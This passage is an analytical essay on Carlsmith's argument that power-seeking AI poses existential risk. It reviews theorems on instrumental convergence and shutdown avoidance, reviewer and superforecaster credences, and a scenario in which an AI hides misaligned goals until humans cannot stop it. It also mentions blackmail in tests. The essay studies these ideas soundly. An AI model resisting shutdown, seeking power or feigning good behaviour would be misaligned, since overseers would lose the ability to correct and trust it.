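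Two later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent choose optimally. The agent only has to be "retargetable", which means roughly that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that picks A if it is given the number 1 and B if it is given any number from 2 to 6. The procedure doesn't choose optimally, but five of its six settings lead to B. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks A, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

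Turner now prefers this version. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and says the 2022 paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he had already used the original theorem to argue that maximising an objective seems an "improper frame" for producing the alignment properties we want. This suggests reading the theorem as a warning against building AI systems that maximise an objective, as well as a prediction about whatever systems people build.

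Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They consider a trained agent that can be shut down in a situation its training data did not cover, and whose reward function makes shutting down the better choice. They then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can revisit repeatedly. The swap leaves all the rewards in the training data unchanged, so both reward functions fit the data equally well. But with the swapped rewards, an agent that gives enough weight to the future avoids shutdown, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly, whereas it can enter the shutdown state only once.

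This is an improvement, because it considers only goals that the training data leave open. But two goals can fit the same data without being equally likely to emerge from training. Ngo and colleagues argue, without relying on counting, that training could favour the dangerous goals. If a system with a misaligned goal behaved well only to avoid penalties, it would still earn high reward, and training would reinforce that goal. This would explain how such a goal could survive training, though the system would have to acquire it first.

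### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how much we could predict about the choices of a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her goals were random. He assumes that we expect her to like every possible world equally, that she is equally likely to like a world more or less than we expect, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. He also lets her care about how she reaches an outcome. For example, if her main desire is to calculate digits of π, she might not want to take time off to disempower humanity.

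If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, Gallow proves that each is equally likely to be the better one by her lights, whatever the acts are. He does find three biases in more complicated cases:

- **Less left to chance.** When there are at least three acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one with predictable results. A gamble over many worlds averages out her likes and dislikes, so it is less likely to be the best act, or the worst. In an illustration with three acts, their probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
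- **Keeping her desires.** In many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because a future self with other desires might choose something she doesn't want.
- **More choices later.** Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She will probably wait on the first day, since she would otherwise have to like the first prize better than all the later ones.

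The third bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely than its alternatives while leaving it unlikely. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

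One reader of a draft objected that Gallow's models leave out the choices that matter most, those in which an agent first improves its position to pursue its goals later. The example with four end states helps show why this matters. Shutting down and any one particular plan for staying on are equally likely to be the better option, as Gallow's result implies. But three of the four plans begin with staying on, so staying on is the best first move three quarters of the time.

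The reader imagined an agent with a million moves, each able to change the world slightly. It could use its first move to develop a technology that makes every later move more effective. An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but nearly all the best plans might still begin with developing the technology. Gallow's third bias doesn't cover this case, because the technology needn't add later choices and could just let each one accomplish more. Gallow replied that he didn't know what random desires would favour here, partly because powerful plans may leave more to chance.

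I think the reader is right that the fifty-fifty result for pairs of plans is no evidence against instrumental convergence. But the example works because the technology takes up only one move out of a million and helps with almost everything. Whether AI systems have many options this favorable in the real world is an empirical question.

### Ranking options by power

Tarsney also starts from random goals, but he makes fewer assumptions about them than Gallow and looks for kinds of power that such agents would tend to choose. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give those outcomes a wider range of probabilities. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival is roughly such an option, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever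 would have happened without it.

A stronger result holds if an option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. An agent with random goals is then practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. We can illustrate the choice used in his proof with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and then gives it one of the other nine at random. The other lets it raise the chance of an outcome of its choice to 1/4, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/12. The table gives the expected value of each option for two agents that value every outcome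 at either 0 or 1.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which option each agent would regard as more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

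This problem disappears with absolute power, because the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty would suit both agents perfectly. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI with something like a decisive strategic advantage than about AI systems in a world of many powerful actors, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

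Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random. He also leaves open what happens if agents are averse to seeking power for its own sake, though he suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But we would know something about a real AI, including whether its developers had tried to instil the aversion. Still, he points out that precise probabilities may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be worrying enough.

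### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that even if we accept Turner's theorem, it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One of his objections is that avoiding shutdown belongs to a later stage of the argument. It helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, but not why an AI would try. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's claim that flawed planners tend to seek power, since an AI that resists shutdown because of a flawed objective is already engaged in misaligned power-seeking as he defines it.

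Another objection concerns counting states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If nine such states replace shutdown in the earlier example, the best of the twelve end states is in Dreamland three quarters of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now go there, and developers could easily make AI systems safe. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep and one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means that we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and that number was the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown.

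I think Dreamland is a good reason not to take figures like 3/4 literally, since they depend on how we divide the world into states. It is a weaker objection to the idea that staying on is useful for many goals, because the things an AI could do by staying on differ in ways that matter for many goals.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not shuffled versions of them. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values helping at 1 and the crimes at −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle these numbers, a crime comes out best in three quarters of the arrangements, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion further. But he didn't avoid becoming a criminal by luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. An AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably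 good training might be no more likely than he was to end up with shuffled values. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about how good that training will be, and the theorem can't settle the question because it doesn't model training.

### The step the theorems support

The theorems mainly support the second step of Carlsmith's reasoning, that power would promote the system's objective. They make it credible that staying in operation and keeping options open would help with a wide range of goals, at least where shutdown rules out many possibilities. They don't support the first step, that the system is planning in pursuit of a flawed objective, because keeping options open helps with good goals too. They also don't show whether a particular system's incentive to seek power would outweigh its other motivations. The objections to counting do little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, because he never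 assumes that goals are random and argues instead from what money, computing power and influence can do in the actual world.

The theorems also don't establish whether humans would lose power if an AI gained it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza at no one else's expense. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, so the argument depends on AI systems having goals that conflict with ours and being unwilling to defer to us.

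## How likely did Carlsmith and his reviewers think it was, and where did they disagree?

No theorem tells us how AI systems will turn out, so Carlsmith attached credences, or subjective probabilities, to his six premises. In 2021, Carlsmith gave premise 1 a credence of 65%. He then gave each later premise a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones were true: 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying them gives his estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070:

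0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith's figure for premise 1 is based on forecasts of AI progress that he did not defend in the report, and he said he hadn't thought very much about premise 6. He explained his figures for premises 2 through 5 in more detail.

Carlsmith gave premise 2, on incentives, a probability of 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem necessary or very helpful for many tasks that people want done. He left the other 20% mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.

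Carlsmith gave premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, a probability of only 40%. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any input. He was much less sure that it would be hard to prevent power-seeking on the inputs a system would actually receive, because developers can penalise the power-seeking they see and limit what a system can do. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless a system was actively hiding them.

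Carlsmith put 65% on premise 4, which requires over a trillion dollars of damage. He reasoned that if premises 2 and 3 are true, people are probably building systems that are dangerous but tempting to use. He thought less responsible developers would take the risk and others would feel pressure to follow. However, he also expected earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings, which made the damage less likely.

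Carlsmith gave premise 5 a 40% probability because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity. But if people had let AI systems do that much damage, they might not regain control.

Carlsmith said these numbers should be "held very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2070 estimate.

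### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft. They filled in its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, commenting on each stage of the argument and giving a rough probability for each premise and for the whole. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, many with his replies. An economist wrote another but declined to make it public.

Four of the named reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The others work mainly on AI or forecasting. The reviewers' overall estimates are below, with Carlsmith's for comparison.

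| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | A main reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | Expects capable AI soon and a poor response |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Useful warnings may never come |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Many developers could each cause a disaster |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Aligned AI systems might counter misaligned ones |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Decisions to use AI may be biased |
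| Carlsmith | 5% | |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | More hopeful about avoiding large failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expects capable AI later |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Warnings would prevent large failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Correcting failures is fairly easy |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Training against power-seeking may be easy |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Human misuse may bring earlier warnings |
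| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts instrumental convergence |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The reviewers' reasons are more informative than an average of the estimates, which would mean little because Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers at random and they had all read Carlsmith's own figures.

### Fire exits, toy cars and couch potatoes

Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thought the least convincing part of the report was the step from flawed objectives to power-seeking. He gave premise 3 a probability of only 15%. He accepted that harmful ways of gaining power would serve the vast majority of possible objectives, but he did not accept that we should expect a flawed planner to pursue them.

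Suppose developers penalise an AI for many kinds of violence and for walking through doors marked "FIRE EXIT", but its training environment has only one such door. The AI learns to reject violence in general but avoids only that one door, so in a new building it walks through the fire exits and still harms nobody. Its objectives are flawed, but it doesn't seek power. Unlike the grid AI, which never thinks of seizing control, this AI can consider violence and give it a low rating.

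Carlsmith replied that this was a useful kind of example, because a failure to care about fire exits doesn't look like an objective that more power would serve. He suggested that objectives to bring about outcomes may lead to power-seeking more readily than objectives about how to act, though he had meant his argument to cover both. This is a significant concession, because it means a flaw in an AI's objectives isn't enough by itself to lead to power-seeking. His 2025 framework makes this clearer by requiring that the AI care about some outcome in the world.

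Another of Garfinkel's examples is a toy car that can either leave its engine off or start it and then choose among many speeds. Starting the engine is useful for nearly every possible goal for the car's movements. But if people consistently penalise the car for starting, it will quickly learn not to. Adding thousands more speeds would make starting useful for even more goals without making the training any harder. The example is an effective reply to anyone who infers from the theorems on power-seeking that power-seeking is hard to train away. It is less effective against Carlsmith's worry about advanced planners, which may have many ways of gaining power that nobody thought to penalise.

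Garfinkel also worried that talking about "objectives" makes harmless planners sound harder to build than they are. A couch potato, for example, plans and understands the world but mostly stays home playing video games. If we imagine each of his desires as a powerful rocket strapped to an object, it seems he would stay home only if the rockets balanced perfectly, but we don't ordinarily explain a quiet life that way. Carlsmith replied that the hard part is building a couch potato who also greatly outperforms humans at things like science, strategy and hacking, though he admitted that many excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes.

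Finally, Garfinkel asked how training could turn a helpful assistant into a world conqueror, since human judges would apparently have to reward a long series of clumsy and increasingly alarming attempts at conquest. Carlsmith was more worried that judges would reward good behaviour that came from bad motives. An AI trained to do science might come to want knowledge above everything else, realise that people would stop it if it acted on this now, and behave well until people could no longer stop it, so the judges would never see a clumsy attempt. But Carlsmith called this "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

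Garfinkel considered it an open question whether a useful AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crashing or trousers exploding. Planes tend to crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, whereas trousers don't explode unless someone fills the pockets with gunpowder. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said that if instrumental convergence is false, "things are really looking up".

### Three philosophers

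Thorstad's overall estimate is about one in five million, mainly because he gave premise 3 a probability of only 0.1% and premise 5 only 0.5%. Carlsmith gave each of these premises 40%, and using his figures for both would raise Thorstad's result about 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. Doubt about AI progress does not explain the low estimate, since Thorstad gave premise 1 a probability of 75%.

He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, a complaint that Thorstad developed at length in 2026. But as Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Thorstad mainly argues that the case for convergence is weak, and doesn't offer a comprehensive argument against it. Weak support for a claim is a reason not to be confident in it, but doesn't justify giving it a probability of one in a thousand. The misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests also makes that figure harder to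 defend, although the tests used fictional dilemmas and premise 3 concerns the situations that AI systems meet in use.

Wallace gave premise 1 only 10%, partly because he expected capable systems to arrive later. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's motivations to build an advanced planner at all, and doubted that they would teach it goals with anything as crude as training data. Events have counted against both views, since developers do train capable agents on data and feedback, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 show how much work it takes to find out what such a model is trying to do.

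Tarsney differed from Carlsmith less sharply. He gave premise 4 a probability of 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. He also thought it plausible that in cases where AI systems disempowered humans, humans should have handed them power anyway. That view bears on premise 6, to which he gave 80%.

### Would people respond in time?

Soares, who then led an AI risk organisation called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his hope was that capable AI might take longer than he expected.

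Soares's argument did not require alignment to be extraordinarily difficult, only too difficult to finish between when someone first builds a sufficiently capable system and when someone uses one recklessly. He expected that period to be short and badly managed. If an AI drew up plans to kill everyone, he imagined that its developers would retrain it until the plans stopped appearing and then carry on. Carlsmith thought such a discovery would cause much more alarm. He also expected developers to have years of experience with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from.

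Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about how the world would respond to a warning. Soares pointed out that COVID-19 had cost around ten trillion dollars and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but cited the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He argued that an AI that killed 50 million people before humans regained control would provoke an extreme response. Soares agreed that this might be enough but thought it unlikely to happen, because an AI able to do that much damage could probably also stop humans from regaining control. Carlsmith said he was considering a higher figure for premise 5 for a similar reason.

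Soares and Carlsmith also had different ideas of planning. Soares thought any AI that can design a complicated machine that works in the real world must already be planning in the relevant sense. Carlsmith wasn't sure that this kind of planning would lead to power-seeking. He noted that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking all the other steps that might help them survive it. An AI could likewise be very good at one kind of design without seeking power whenever power would be useful.

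Lifland, a forecaster, thought that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI will take over, when safety requires that no developer release a dangerous system. For example, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64%. Lifland suggested looking for "win conditions", meaning situations that make a good outcome very likely. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as human misuse of AI, but agreed that the report could say more about the need to reach a point where nobody uses dangerous systems.

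### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's method can make an argument look improbable just because its author divided it into many steps. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Three such steps multiply to 12.5%, and six multiply to about 1.6%. Soares worried that this "multiple-stage fallacy" explained most of Carlsmith's 5%.

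Multiplying probabilities works if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but this can be hard because the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless and a 50% chance that it is careful. Each of three bad events has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each event then has an overall probability of 50%, and someone who multiplied these figures would get 12.5%. The true chance of all three is 36.5%. The first event is good evidence that the world is careless, so the probability of the second should rise to 82% after the first happens, and that of the third to 89% after both have happened.

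Carlsmith had already listed the risk of underestimating such correlations among his cautions, and warned that the total may depend too much on the number of premises. In an appendix, he reduced the argument to three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He also restated both the short and long versions as claims that each step would not happen, and arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But he deliberately made his answers consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not independent support for 5%.

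Soares argued that survival requires several things to go right. He thought the positive versions missed this because they still made catastrophe depend on every premise holding, and survival on only one failing. For example, he supposed that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these were 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%.

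Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since people might solve an easy problem in less than twenty years. He added that some claims do have many independent parts and should get very low probabilities, such as the claim that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, just after you win the lottery. He believed his three-premise version was about as short as the argument could be, because capable AI must arrive, alignment must be a problem, and people must fail to solve it. Soares agreed that some arguments have many necessary parts, but still thought Carlsmith should have divided the case for survival into parts rather than the case for catastrophe.

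Neither way of dividing the problem is inherently better. Soares's objection is a good reason to compare a direct estimate with the product of the premises' probabilities. The two differed a lot for at least one reviewer, Kokotajlo, whose six figures multiply to about 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. The objection doesn't show which of two such numbers is right. It also can't by itself explain the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, because Soares still got about 69% when he estimated all six premises.

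### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid for a review by people outside the usual circle of AI risk researchers. Under a $231,000 contract, the company Good Judgment recruited "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them reviewed the report and answered much the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one about the multiple-stage fallacy. They first worked alone, then on a shared platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. The final figures are medians of everyone's last forecast, after a round of updates in May 2023.

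| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

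The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for these multiply to about 42%, compared with 21% for his. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to about 25%. They expected misaligned systems to be a likely problem, then, but one that people would contain. (All six medians multiply to only 0.2%. This needn't conflict with the overall median of 1%, because the product of several medians is generally not the median of the products.)

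In a separate set of questions, they put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control systems by 2200.

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their track record should count when the questions were about the distant future. He also thought premise 6 was largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

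Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a different tournament, held in 2022. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Domain experts also underestimated progress, but less badly, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. This is a reason to distrust low superforecaster estimates of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates for premises 4 and 5, which depend on how institutions respond to failures.

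Public estimates still vary just as widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures ranging from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

### Premises 1 and 2 at the end of 2026

Carlsmith made his 65% and 80% forecasts in 2021, and they are now out of date. Premise 2 now looks true, because companies compete to build and sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and a broad understanding of the world makes those agents more useful. Premise 1 is true already or close to it. Leading systems outperform the best humans at some demanding intellectual work, and models showed strategic awareness in Anthropic's blackmail tests. It is still debatable whether they are good enough across a whole field such as science or business strategy, and how far they have objectives of their own,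 but these doubts are unlikely to last until 2070.

According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. This is consistent with premise 1, which doesn't require the ability to take over.

If we treat both premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other figures, we get

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 9.9%

The same change affects the reviewers' estimates very differently. Wallace's rises from 2% to about 21%, since his optimism came mostly from premise 1. He gave no figure for premise 6, so this is his estimate of the chance of disempowerment. Tarsney's rises to 8%, Garfinkel's only to about 1.7%, and Thorstad's stays far below one in 100,000.

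The 9.9% figure is not an up-to-date version of Carlsmith's estimate, because his other credences assumed that capable systems would arrive at some point before 2070, and we now know they are arriving near the beginning of that period. He gave premise 3 only 40% partly because "50 years is a long time" to make progress on alignment, and much of that time is gone if the systems are already here. An early arrival also leaves more than forty years for premises 4 and 5 to come true before the deadline. If AI systems speed up their own development, as Carlsmith warned in 2021, people will have less time to learn from each failure before the next generation arrives.

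Other considerations lower the estimate. Developers can now study real agents, as Carlsmith expected when he disagreed with Soares, and the agents in the two 2026 benchmarks rarely sought power during ordinary work. If the shorter preparation time raised the probability of premise 3 to 60%, the total would be about 15%. If experience with real systems lowered that probability to 20%, the total would be about 5%, Carlsmith's original estimate.
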